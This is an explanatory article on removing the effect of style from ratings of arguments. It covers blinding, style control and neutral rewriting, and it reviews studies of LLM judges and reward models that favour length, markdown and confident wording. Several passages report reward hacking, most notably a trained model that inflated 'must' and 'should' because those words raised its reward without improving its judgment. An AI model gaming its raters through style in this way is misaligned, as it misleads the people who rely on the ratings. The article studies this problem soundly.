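# Removing the effect of style from ratings of arguments: blinding, statistical controls and neutral rewriting

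## Why ratings of arguments mix style with soundness

Teachers grade essays, debate websites rank arguments, and AI companies collect ratings to train language models, which now do some of the rating themselves. Whether the rater is a person or a model, the score depends partly on the argument's reasoning and partly on its presentation, such as how long it is, how confident it sounds, whether it has headings, and whose name is at the top. Anyone who wants to know which arguments are good has to separate the effect of reasoning from that of presentation.

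Researchers control for this in three main ways. Blinding hides information that should not affect the verdict, such as the author's identity. Statistical correction, or style control, estimates how much style features (measurable properties of presentation, such as length or the number of hedging words) raise ratings, and subtracts that amount from the scores. Neutral rewriting puts each argument into the same plain style before anyone judges it, while keeping its premises, inferences and qualifications. All three methods assume that someone can tell presentation from reasoning, which is harder than it sounds with moral arguments.

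### Persuasiveness and soundness

Persuasiveness is how strongly an argument moves its audience, or how convincing they say it is. Soundness is its merit as reasoning, meaning whether its premises are true and support its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the strict definition that logicians use for deductive arguments. An argument is valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, the argument that toasters are made of gold, and golden things are time-travel devices, so toasters are time-travel devices, is valid but unsound because its premises are false. Most everyday arguments offer looser support for their conclusions, but we can still ask whether their premises are true and whether they support the conclusion.

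The persuasiveness–soundness gap is the approval an argument receives beyond what its soundness warrants. An invented example shows how one can open up:

> Let there be no doubt: the sick come to a hospital in trust, and trust is sacred. Nobody who has lain awake under the cold lights of a ward, with life itself in the hands of strangers, should ever be deceived by those strangers. The right not to be deceived is no courtesy, to be granted when convenient and withdrawn when awkward; it is the very ground on which medicine stands. It follows, beyond all serious dispute, that a hospital must disclose every error it makes, including those that harmed no one. Every decent person already knows this.

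Without the ornament, very little remains:

- Premise: patients have a right not to be deceived, and hospitals must respect it.
- Conclusion: hospitals must disclose every harmless error.

The conclusion does not follow as written. It would follow if the text added the premise that silence about a harmless error is deception, but that premise is open to doubt. Suppose a nurse gives a vitamin tablet an hour late, no harm results, and nobody mentions it. Perhaps the patient assumes that everything went to plan, and the hospital deceives them by letting that false belief stand. Or perhaps deceiving people takes more than failing to mention something they never asked about. The text never addresses this question in its almost one hundred words, and a reader still thinking about the cold lights of the ward may accept the missing step without noticing it.

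None of this refutes the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Hospitals may have other good reasons to disclose harmless errors, such as learning from them. A rater who agrees with the conclusion may therefore be right and still overrate this argument for it.

Persuasiveness and merit overlap. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, compared the results of persuasion experiments with what argumentation theorists recommend and found little conflict. Messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion outright (a correlation of about .10 across 17 studies), spelled out their supporting arguments (.14 across 18) or refuted objections instead of ignoring them (.08 across 42). Good arguments generally persuaded more than poor ones, and their advantage grew when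 audiences examined the message closely.

However, correlations of that size leave most of the variation in persuasion unexplained. Messages that mentioned opposing considerations without rebutting them were also slightly less persuasive than messages that ignored them (−.05 across 65 studies), which is a problem for moral argument in particular. O'Keefe treats mentioning a consideration without rebutting it as evading the duty to defend one's view. But sometimes an opposing consideration has real weight and no rebuttal, and an honest author can only admit it.

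Being open to persuasion is not a fault in a rater either. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models as aids to judges and officials, says that a decision-maker should yield to compelling legal arguments without being impressionable.

### No answer key for moral arguments

Raters could learn to discount charm if they could check their verdicts against known answers, as they can in some fields. A customer who knows nothing about engines can still see whether the mechanic got the car to start. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field "subtle" when outsiders have no such test, and a "cognitive island" when it also has no links to another field that has one. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work, which gives outsiders a reason to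 trust the physicists. Morality has no obvious link of this kind. Nguyen counts it among the most likely cognitive islands because recognising good moral advice already takes decent moral judgment, but he doesn't try to prove that it is one. He also repeats the epistemologist Alvin Goldman's warning that skill in debate is an imperfect sign of expertise. It may still be the most visible sign available to a novice in a field that is a cognitive island.

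Nobody can look up whether silence about a late tablet is deception, so researchers who score moral reasoning need a substitute for the missing answer. One option is a rubric. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning in language models, experts wrote 23,018 criteria covering 1,000 cases and weighted each criterion by importance, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. The rubrics usefully fix in advance what a rater should look for, but they still rest on expert opinion about what good reasoning contains. One group of criteria also covers whether a response expresses its reasoning clearly and systematically, so presentation still affects the score. Another option, which takes less work, is to ask raters which argument is better and treat their answers as a measure of merit.

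### Three kinds of argument quality

One argument can be better than another in several ways. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onward and arranges them into a taxonomy with three main dimensions, eleven components and a score for overall quality. The taxonomy is still a standard reference, and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reprints its definitions.

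| Dimension | What it requires | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for drawing it | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | The argument persuades its target audience, or strengthens their agreement | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
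| Reasonableness (dialectic) | The argument helps to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to resolving the issue, rebuttal of foreseeable counter-arguments |

Cogency comes closest to soundness, but Wachsmuth and colleagues require premises to be rationally worthy of belief rather than true, because truth is often unclear. In their opening example, the premises are that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life and that execution violates this right. The reasoning is clear and informally correct, yet some people will reject the first premise, especially if a particular murder case has upset them.

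Effectiveness includes style by definition. An argument rates higher on effectiveness when its author seems credible, when it stirs emotions that make the audience more receptive, when its language is clear and suits the occasion, and when its parts are in the right order. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) gives a simplified definition of credibility, in which the reasons make the author "seem trustworthy and knowledgeable". A confident tone can create that impression regardless of the premises. The hospital text would probably do well on emotional appeal and arrangement. It should do badly on sufficiency, a component of cogency, because its one stated premise is not enough to support the conclusion.

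Some aspects of effectiveness, such as clarity, also support the reasoning, because readers cannot assess an inference they cannot follow. Wachsmuth and colleagues call clarity a prerequisite for persuading by reasons.

Even specialists seem to find it difficult to rate the three dimensions separately. Three of the taxonomy's authors scored 304 texts from debate websites on a scale from 1 to 3, and their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81. Effectiveness correlated more strongly with the sufficiency of the premises (.73) than with any of its own five components, the highest of which was arrangement (.54). Good reasoning may persuade people, or a rater's general impression of quality may influence every score they give. The correlations fit both explanations, and both probably contribute.

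Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, provide more direct evidence that surface features matter. They trained simple statistical models to predict the same experts' scores from the texts. A model given only measures of length, such as counts of words and sentences, predicted overall quality with an average error of .36 points. Guessing the mean score every time gave an error of .45, and a model given all eight types of feature did no better than length alone (.37). Wachsmuth and Werner allow that good arguments may need a certain length, but they conclude that this bias toward length puts the validity of the scores in question.

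*Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) compares versions of the same claim, so the content stays nearly constant. Its dataset contains 210,222 before-and-after pairs from Kialo, a debate website where users edit one another's claims and moderators approve the changes. Moderators had labelled 59,690 of the edits as corrections of typing or grammar. In a sample of 315 revisions of various types, two of the researchers judged that 93% improved the claim. One edit changes "insure" to "ensure" in a claim about elections and the independence of judges. The claim reads better after the correction, but the case for it has not changed. A rater can reasonably prefer the corrected version, but it would be a mistake to treat that preference as evidence of soundness.

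### From comparisons to scores

Many studies ask raters to compare two arguments at a time instead of giving each one a mark. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, explain that choosing between two items is easier than assigning a number and produces more consistent data. A list of wins and losses is not yet a ranking, though, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each argument *i* a positive strength γ_i and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

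P(*i* beats *j*) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

Software then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose 20 raters compare the florid hospital text with a plain version that has the same premise and the same missing step, and 15 prefer the florid one. The estimated probability that the florid text wins is 15/20 = 0.75, so the model rates it three times as strong as the plain version. Only ratios matter, so we can give the plain version a strength of 1 and the florid text a strength of 3. If the plain version beats a third argument in two comparisons out of three, the third argument has a strength of 0.5. The model then predicts that the florid text would beat the third argument 3/(3 + 0.5) ≈ 86% of the time, although no rater has compared the two.

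Researchers often write the strength as γ = e^θ and report θ. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) does this, and ranks debaters both by crowd preference and by formal adjudication. On that scale the florid text leads the plain one by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The two versions are equally sound by construction, so this lead is entirely due to style. The formula gives each argument a single number and has no term for why raters preferred it, so a lead of 1.10 from style looks the same in the final ranking as one from better premises.

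### Language models as raters

The number of comparisons grows quickly and human raters cost money, so researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) as judges. Ocampo and colleagues tested twelve LLMs against crowdworkers' choices in 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments, with separate verdicts for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The best, Llama-70B, agreed only moderately with the crowdworkers, scoring .493 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were consistent across three runs, with at most 7.75% of the labels differing. Only one crowdworker had labelled each pair, so it is unclear how much closer the models could have come, and two people might not have agreed much better.

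Ratings also affect what language models write. Developers train reward models to predict ratings, commonly by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to human comparisons, and then use the predicted scores to train other models. Those models learn to produce whatever raters like, whether raters like it for good reasons or bad.

At Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) followed this process for moral arguments in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They used ratings as the reward because no rule can verify an ethical justification. Instead of training a separate reward model, they had a small language model write eight arguments about each moral dilemma, compare them in pairs using the taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues, and learn to write more like the winners. When the model chose the same argument in both orders of presentation, its choice matched human preference 78.5% of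 the time. But its overall verdicts agreed most often with its verdicts on rhetoric, whereas a larger model's overall verdicts agreed most often with its own verdicts on logic.

Training changed the style of the arguments. Words such as "must" and "should" became more frequent by one standard deviation, or about a quarter of one after adjusting for answer length, while "because" and "though" became rarer. On difficult dilemmas from an outside test, the model reversed its verdict less often when the researchers swapped the order of the options (6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%). Its moral judgment did not improve correspondingly. It sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of cases against 45.3%), and its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

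De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that words of necessity, such as "must", had a stronger positive link with the reward than any other language feature they tracked. They had foreseen that answers could gain reward through length, a feature of style, and penalised long answers throughout training, but they had not penalised words of necessity.

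## Choosing which features of an argument to remove

A control removes only the features that someone lists. To decide what to list, we need to know whether a feature changes ratings and whether removing it leaves the argument's reasoning intact. Researchers have tested how length, formatting, fluency and expressed confidence affect ratings. Most of them used scientific papers or answers to questions, so their results are only a rough guide to how raters treat moral arguments.

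### Length

People tend to favour longer answers, whether or not they think they want them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured, but the survey of priorities did not ask about it.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous AI answers. An answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for formatting, vocabulary and which model wrote it. The figure was 44.6% where answers were short and 6.3% where they were long. Readers who wanted complete answers would vote this way, since a short answer is more likely to leave something out.

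Votes cannot show whether readers liked the length or the content that came with it. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated the two by constructing pairs of answers to 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following:

- In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, with more elaboration but no new facts. A fair judge should declare a tie.
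- In 25 pairs, a full answer of about 485 words faced a copy cut to roughly 40% of its length. A fair judge should prefer the full answer.
- In 50 pairs, the same content appeared once in plain prose and once in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and a fair judge should again declare a tie.

Five LLM judges compared the pairs between April and June 2025. The preference scores below are the share of verdicts for the padded or markdown version minus the share for the other version, so 0 means no preference and +1 means the judge always chose the padded or markdown version.

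| Judge | Preference for the longer, padded answer | Chose the full answer over the cut one | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |

Three judges favoured the padded text, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter text. Claude's margin was only six verdicts in 50, which could be chance, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding by 20. Even so, a single length penalty for all five judges would correct some and make others favour brevity. Some of the preference for padding may also be due to other changes in the text, because a model that lengthens a text rarely changes only its length.

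Other evidence for a length preference in recent judges is weaker. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of human preferences between long answers, Gemini 2.5 disagreed with the human choice in 432 test cases and picked the longer answer in 248 of them (57%), which is not far above half.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer an explanation of why judges reward length at all. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

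quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that could not be predicted from the question. On this account, judges rate longer answers higher because they usually have more information mass.

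Hu and colleagues tested the idea with a late-2023 version of GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Answers pasted three times in a row won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, even though their information mass was about the same as the originals'. GPT-4's detailed answers beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones. So length alone did not determine the judge's choices. However, three newer judges preferred Soumik's padded answers, which contained no new facts. Judges seem to detect crude repetition more easily than elaboration that resembles content.

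Real information can mislead a judge too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare two answers about an image, where the more informative answer may be wrong. When it was wrong in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A moral argument can mislead a judge in the same way by offering five considerations when only one bears on the conclusion.

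### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took AI answers that contained a particular feature, removed it, and asked models to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. With ties counted as half a win, an unbiased judge would prefer the version with the feature about 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it 89.5% of the time for bold text, 88.75% for an affirmative tone, 87.25% for links, 86.75% for emoji, 80.5% for exclamation marks and 75.75% for lists.

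Reward models varied much more, with preferences for bold text ranging from 37.5% to 99.25%. One of them, OffsetBias, was made by retraining another reward model on data designed to reduce several biases, but not formatting biases. The retraining lowered the preference for bold from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Soumik found that strong formatting preferences persisted into 2025 in four of five judges, while GPT-4o had little preference. The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, but for creative writing Gemini scored only +0.25 and Claude 0, and GPT-4o favoured plain prose (−0.45). Headings and lists probably help a reader follow a calculation, so part of the preference may be reasonable.

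To see whether people also prefer markdown, Soumik had two annotators choose which version they would rather read in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. Soumik concludes that the first four judges are biased. But the check was small, and one annotator was Soumik, who knew the purpose of the study. The two annotators also agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The gap between the annotators and the Gemini models is too wide for these problems to explain, but they may explain the smaller gap for Llama.

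French voters also tended to prefer bold text. In data from Zilinskas and colleagues, an advantage of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning after adjustment for other formatting, and 11.0% after further adjustment for length and language. Headings, lists and emoji had smaller associations. The association with bold was strongest in politics and government (+63.7%) and law and justice (+43.9%), the topics nearest to moral argument, though these estimates are imprecise. It was much weaker when users voted after several turns of conversation (+3.1%) than after one (+15.8%). Perhaps people rely on formatting less once they engage with the content, but users chose whether to continue, so the gap may instead reflect differences between those who continued and those who didn't.

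Soumik also tested whether better prompts make judges more reliable, using 400 comparisons with human verdicts from a benchmark called MT-Bench. In the most successful strategy, the judge scored both answers on five criteria, reasoned step by step, and then repeated the process with the answers in reverse order, declaring a tie if the two verdicts differed. Agreement with humans rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. After correction for the 20 statistical comparisons that Soumik made, the gains for Claude and Flash remain significant but the gain for Llama does not. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement to 65.2%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that gain is significant after the correction.

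These judges did not improve by ignoring style. Under the combined strategy, Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and four of the five judges became more favourable to padding, with GPT-4o going from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the markdown preference more, to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of it remained. Agreement with human raters is therefore a poor test of whether a style control works.

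The combined strategy also reduced accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. Every LLMBar comparison has a right answer, so each tie the strategy produced was a mistake. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

### Fluency

Polished prose can make raters more lenient toward false statements. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowdworkers, experts and LLMs to compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. When raters scored several aspects separately instead of giving one overall rating, the LLMs' judgments improved markedly, especially on factual accuracy, but the crowdworkers' did not improve significantly. The study first circulated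 in 2023 and tested models from that time.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sophisticated language has little effect on LLM judges' ratings as long as the grammar is sound. In the experiment, Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, using the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native or non-native writers of English. Both versions were grammatical and kept the scientific content. Six LLM reviewers scored each version separately. They favoured the native-sounding version between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as the other, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

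The null result is fairly convincing, because the researchers checked that their method could detect a preference. When they told three of the reviewers to give weight to linguistic style, those reviewers favoured the native-sounding version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often. Human reviewers may be less tolerant of non-native-sounding English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when it is written that way.

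Another way to measure fluency is perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. Familiar, smooth wording has low perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' preferences correlated only slightly with perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4). Judges also tended to favour English answers to English questions over answers in other languages, and perplexity could not fully explain this preference.

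Varied vocabulary is a stronger candidate for a control, at least with human raters. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the proportion of different words within successive stretches of 50 words, which is nearly independent of total length. A one-standard-deviation advantage on this measure was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. Answers that go into specifics also use more distinct words, so they do not interpret this result as a taste for rich vocabulary. Formulas for reading difficulty explained very little.

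### Expressed confidence

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether adding phrases like "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to an answer changed how five LLM judges, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, rated it. Most judges favored neutral wording most, confident wording slightly less, and uncertain wording least. Given a reference answer to check against, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in neutral wording, 91.2% in confident wording and 73.7% in uncertain wording. For the smallest judge, Llama-3-8B, the acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% when the answers sounded uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo, however, became slightly more likely to accept answers that sounded uncertain.

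The effect was large enough to reverse a ranking. A larger Llama model chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers reduced this to 22.8%.

The same phrases barely affected nine human annotators, whose accuracy was 87.3% for neutral and confident wording and 87.0% for uncertain wording. But the annotators had the reference answer and could check each answer against it, whatever its tone. Nobody has such a reference for a moral argument. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which hedged wording lowered people's trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers. Human raters of moral arguments are more likely to resemble the people in that earlier work than the nine annotators.

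Newer judges still penalise uncertainty. Macharla Vasu and colleagues made a confident and a cautious version of each of their 504 papers, and all six judges favoured the confident version, 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the cautious one. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and the cautious version but not the confident one for 2.8%.

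Most of this effect comes from hedges, the words that qualify a claim, such as "may" and "appears". All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. In follow-up tests on three reviewers, adding hedges to the confident papers lowered their scores every time, but adding boosters such as "clearly" to the cautious ones did not reliably raise theirs. Adding more boosters might have had a larger effect, since they rose only from 1.9 per thousand words in the originals to 3.2 in the confident versions, while hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 in the cautious versions. On present evidence, though, a control that targets only overconfident language would miss the larger problem of cautious papers being marked down.

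### Decoration, correlates and carriers of merit

Whether to remove a feature depends on how it relates to the argument's merit, not only on whether it affects ratings. Some features are decoration, like "Let there be no doubt" at the start of the hospital text. Some only correlate with merit. For example, writers who correct their spelling may also check their premises, but correct spelling doesn't improve the premises. Other features contribute to the merit, and removing them also takes out part of the reasoning.

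In the diagram below, an arrow means that changing the item on the left would change the item on the right.

```
DECORATION
  feature → rating
  merit → rating

CORRELATE OF MERIT
  author's care → feature → rating
  author's care → merit → rating

CARRIER OF MERIT
  feature → rating
  feature → merit → rating
```

In all three cases the feature directly influences the rating, and a style control should remove that influence. The control over-corrects if it also removes influence that the feature has through the argument's merit. Decoration has no influence through merit, so controlling for it doesn't carry this risk.

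When a stylistic feature correlates with quality, deleting it and correcting for it statistically can give different results. Suppose arguments with headings score 10 points higher than arguments without them. Three of those points arise because raters like headings, and the other seven because careful authors use headings and also state their premises in full. Deleting the headings from every argument removes the three points but keeps the seven, since the premises are unchanged. A statistical correction that accounts only for headings subtracts all 10 points, and so penalises careful authors by seven.

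If a feature is a carrier, editing it out of the text can do as much harm as subtracting points for it. The hospital argument lacked a premise linking silence to deception. An author could repair it by adding the premise "Letting a patient go on believing that nothing went wrong is usually deception." This makes the argument better but also longer, and a strict word limit could force the author to cut it again. Removing the word "usually" would also change the argument, because the premise would then cover every case and the nurse's late vitamin tablet would become a possible counterexample. Keeping the word makes the premise more plausible, but it then supports only a weaker conclusion, such as that hospitals should usually disclose harmless errors. Layout can matter too. The missing step was easier to see when the hospital argument was set out as one premise and one conclusion than when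 it was a flowing paragraph.

Hedges make the results on confidence harder to interpret. Macharla Vasu and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to change the wording without changing the strength of the scientific claims, but "the method appears to work" is arguably a weaker claim than "the method works". The cautious versions scored 0.895 on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, and the confident ones scored 0.965. The cautious score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters, so the measure was counting some of those words as content. A reviewer might therefore be right to find the cautious paper less significant, but would be wrong to find it less sound, because the evidence is the same and a weaker claim needs less support.

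Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length for an answer depends on the question. A request to "Explain to me like I'm five" invites a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs a short one. To measure what happens when a control ignores these differences, they trained reward models on human comparisons of answers and tried two existing methods that suppress length uniformly and their own, which first estimates from the question how much length should count.

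| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where length matters | Errors where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Uniform control through the training data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Uniform control inside the model | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Control that depends on the question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The uniform controls fixed many errors of one kind but more than doubled errors of the other, and overall accuracy fell. The adaptive method did slightly better than no control. There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. First, Bu and colleagues sorted the test pairs by comparing the lengths of the answers that people chose and rejected, so a model that stops rewarding length is almost bound to do worse on one group. Second, "accuracy" here means agreement with human choices, which may contain the bias that the control is meant to remove,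 so some of the accuracy could have been lost because the control worked as intended.

An outside standard would settle that, and Zilinskas and colleagues tried several, comparing Compar:IA's ranking of AI models with scores on capability tests that do not depend on votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with a broad index of capabilities. The correlation fell to 0.703 after adjustment for formatting, and to 0.635 after adjustment for length and language as well. The drop from adjusting for formatting could easily be due to chance, so it does not prove over-correction. But these results are not evidence that the adjusted rankings track ability better, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

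Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead of subtracting the effect of length. This removes the advantage of padding, but it also hides any case where the longer answer was better because it was more complete.

### Whether style can be separated from information

Researchers who treat style as noise start from the requirement that two texts with the same content should get the same score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues apply this to peer review, where a paper's rating should not depend on how confident it sounds. Zhang and colleagues add a practical argument that holds even if people like lists and bold text. Changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content, so a system that rewards both will mostly get format. When training examples that favoured lists made up only 0.7% of a reward model's data, its preference for lists rose from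 51% to 77.5%. Rewarding style also discourages honesty, since raters who mark down "I'm not sure" teach authors to hide their doubts.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes the opposite view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human ratings, he writes that style is "intertwined with what the information is". Retellings of known stories become bestsellers, and readers get something new from them. He argues that if a model's answers become clearer or more enjoyable, its users have gained something real, and calling the change "just style" undervalues it. Soumik's results for mathematics give this view some support, because judges liked structure most where it is most useful. So does the taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues, in which readers need clarity before reasons can persuade them.

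Much of the disagreement is about what a score is for. If the score is meant to show which answers people enjoy or find useful, style is part of what they are judging and there is little reason to remove it. Lambert's argument is strong in that case but much weaker when the score is supposed to measure soundness, because an argument can be pleasant to read and still rest on a false premise. Lambert also observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, which is a bias as well as a benefit.

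The inseparability view is still right that some words that look like style are part of the claim, and this narrower point matters for moral arguments. "Must", "should" and "may" are the clearest examples. "Must" only expresses confidence in "this must be true", but in "hospitals must disclose every error" it is part of the conclusion, and softening it to "should consider disclosing" produces a different argument. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues were right to notice the rise of "must" in their model's output, but deleting the word everywhere would change what moral arguments claim as well as removing overconfident wording.

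A practical test is to write the argument with and without the feature and list the premises, inferences and qualifications of each version. If the lists match, the feature doesn't affect the content of that argument and can be removed, even if it generally correlates with merit. If they differ, the feature should stay or its content should be restated in plain words. People will sometimes disagree about whether two lists match, especially over hedges, so a second person should check those cases without seeing the first person's verdict.

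The table applies the test to moral arguments. The rows on vocabulary, obligation and emotive detail are based only on the test, because the experiments above did not vary those features in moral arguments.

| Feature | Decoration when it... | Part of the reasoning when it... | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | repeats or embroiders a point | adds a premise, a relevant case or a reply to an objection | Cut repetition; set no common word limit |
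| Bold, emoji, exclamation marks | adds emphasis | marks which claim is the conclusion | Remove, and label the conclusion in words |
| Headings, lists, numbered steps | breaks up the page | shows which premises support which claim | Give every argument the same layout and keep the links between claims |
| Spelling and grammar | leaves the meaning clear | makes a premise ambiguous | Correct clear slips; flag ambiguous ones without guessing |
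| Unusual vocabulary | replaces an equally exact common word | marks a distinction, such as lying versus withholding | Simplify the first kind only |
| Boosters ("beyond all serious dispute") | asserts certainty without a reason | introduces a reason for certainty | Remove the booster and keep the reason |
| Hedges ("usually", "perhaps") | is a habit of politeness | limits how far or how firmly a claim applies | Keep when in doubt |
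| "Must", "should", "may" | expresses the author's confidence | states the strength of a duty or permission | Keep every statement of duty or permission unchanged |
| Emotive detail | sets a mood, like the cold lights of the ward | tells the reader who suffers and how badly | State the harm plainly and drop the scenery |

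## Blinding raters and wording the question they answer

Some influences on a rating lie outside the argument's text, such as the name above it, the votes below it, its place on the page and the question the rater has to answer. Researchers can control these without editing a single premise, so there is little risk of over-correction. The procedure, in order, is:

1. Remove names, affiliations, labels such as "written by AI", and earlier votes. Otherwise raters may judge the author's reputation or follow the crowd.
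2. Randomise which text comes first, and have LLM judges compare each pair in both orders. Otherwise a habit of choosing the first text looks like a preference for its content.
3. Hide which condition a text belongs to, for example whether it is an original or a rewrite. Raters who know what the researchers hope to find may supply it.
4. Ask how convincing the argument is and how sound it is in separate questions. If the only question is about "quality", each rater decides which of the two to report.
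5. Before raters read the argument, record what they think of its conclusion. Otherwise nobody can tell approval of the reasoning from agreement with the conclusion.
6. After the last rating, ask raters to guess who wrote each text.

The first step takes some judgment when authors mention themselves in their arguments. Suppose someone defends the hospital rule by writing, "In twenty years as a nurse I have never met a patient who didn't want to know." The experience should stay because it is evidence for a premise, but the nurse's name and employer can be removed.

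### What source labels do to ratings

To measure the effect of a label, researchers show different people the same text under different labels. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, did this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written case for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some learned that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some learned nothing about the author. Everyone reported their support for the policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The researchers then fitted a regression of this form:

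support after = constant + β × label + γ × support before + policy effect

Here β is the label's effect on people who started with the same level of support. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval −2.89 to +0.80), and 0.11 points higher than with no label (−1.73 to +1.96). The AI label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

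Disbelief in the labels cannot explain these results, because 92.0% of the people who saw a label believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who didn't, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, which is borderline significant. So there may be a small penalty for AI authorship, but a large one is unlikely for messages like these. The researchers chose little-discussed policies on which people were open to persuasion, and they suspect that labels have especially little effect on factual, logical messages.

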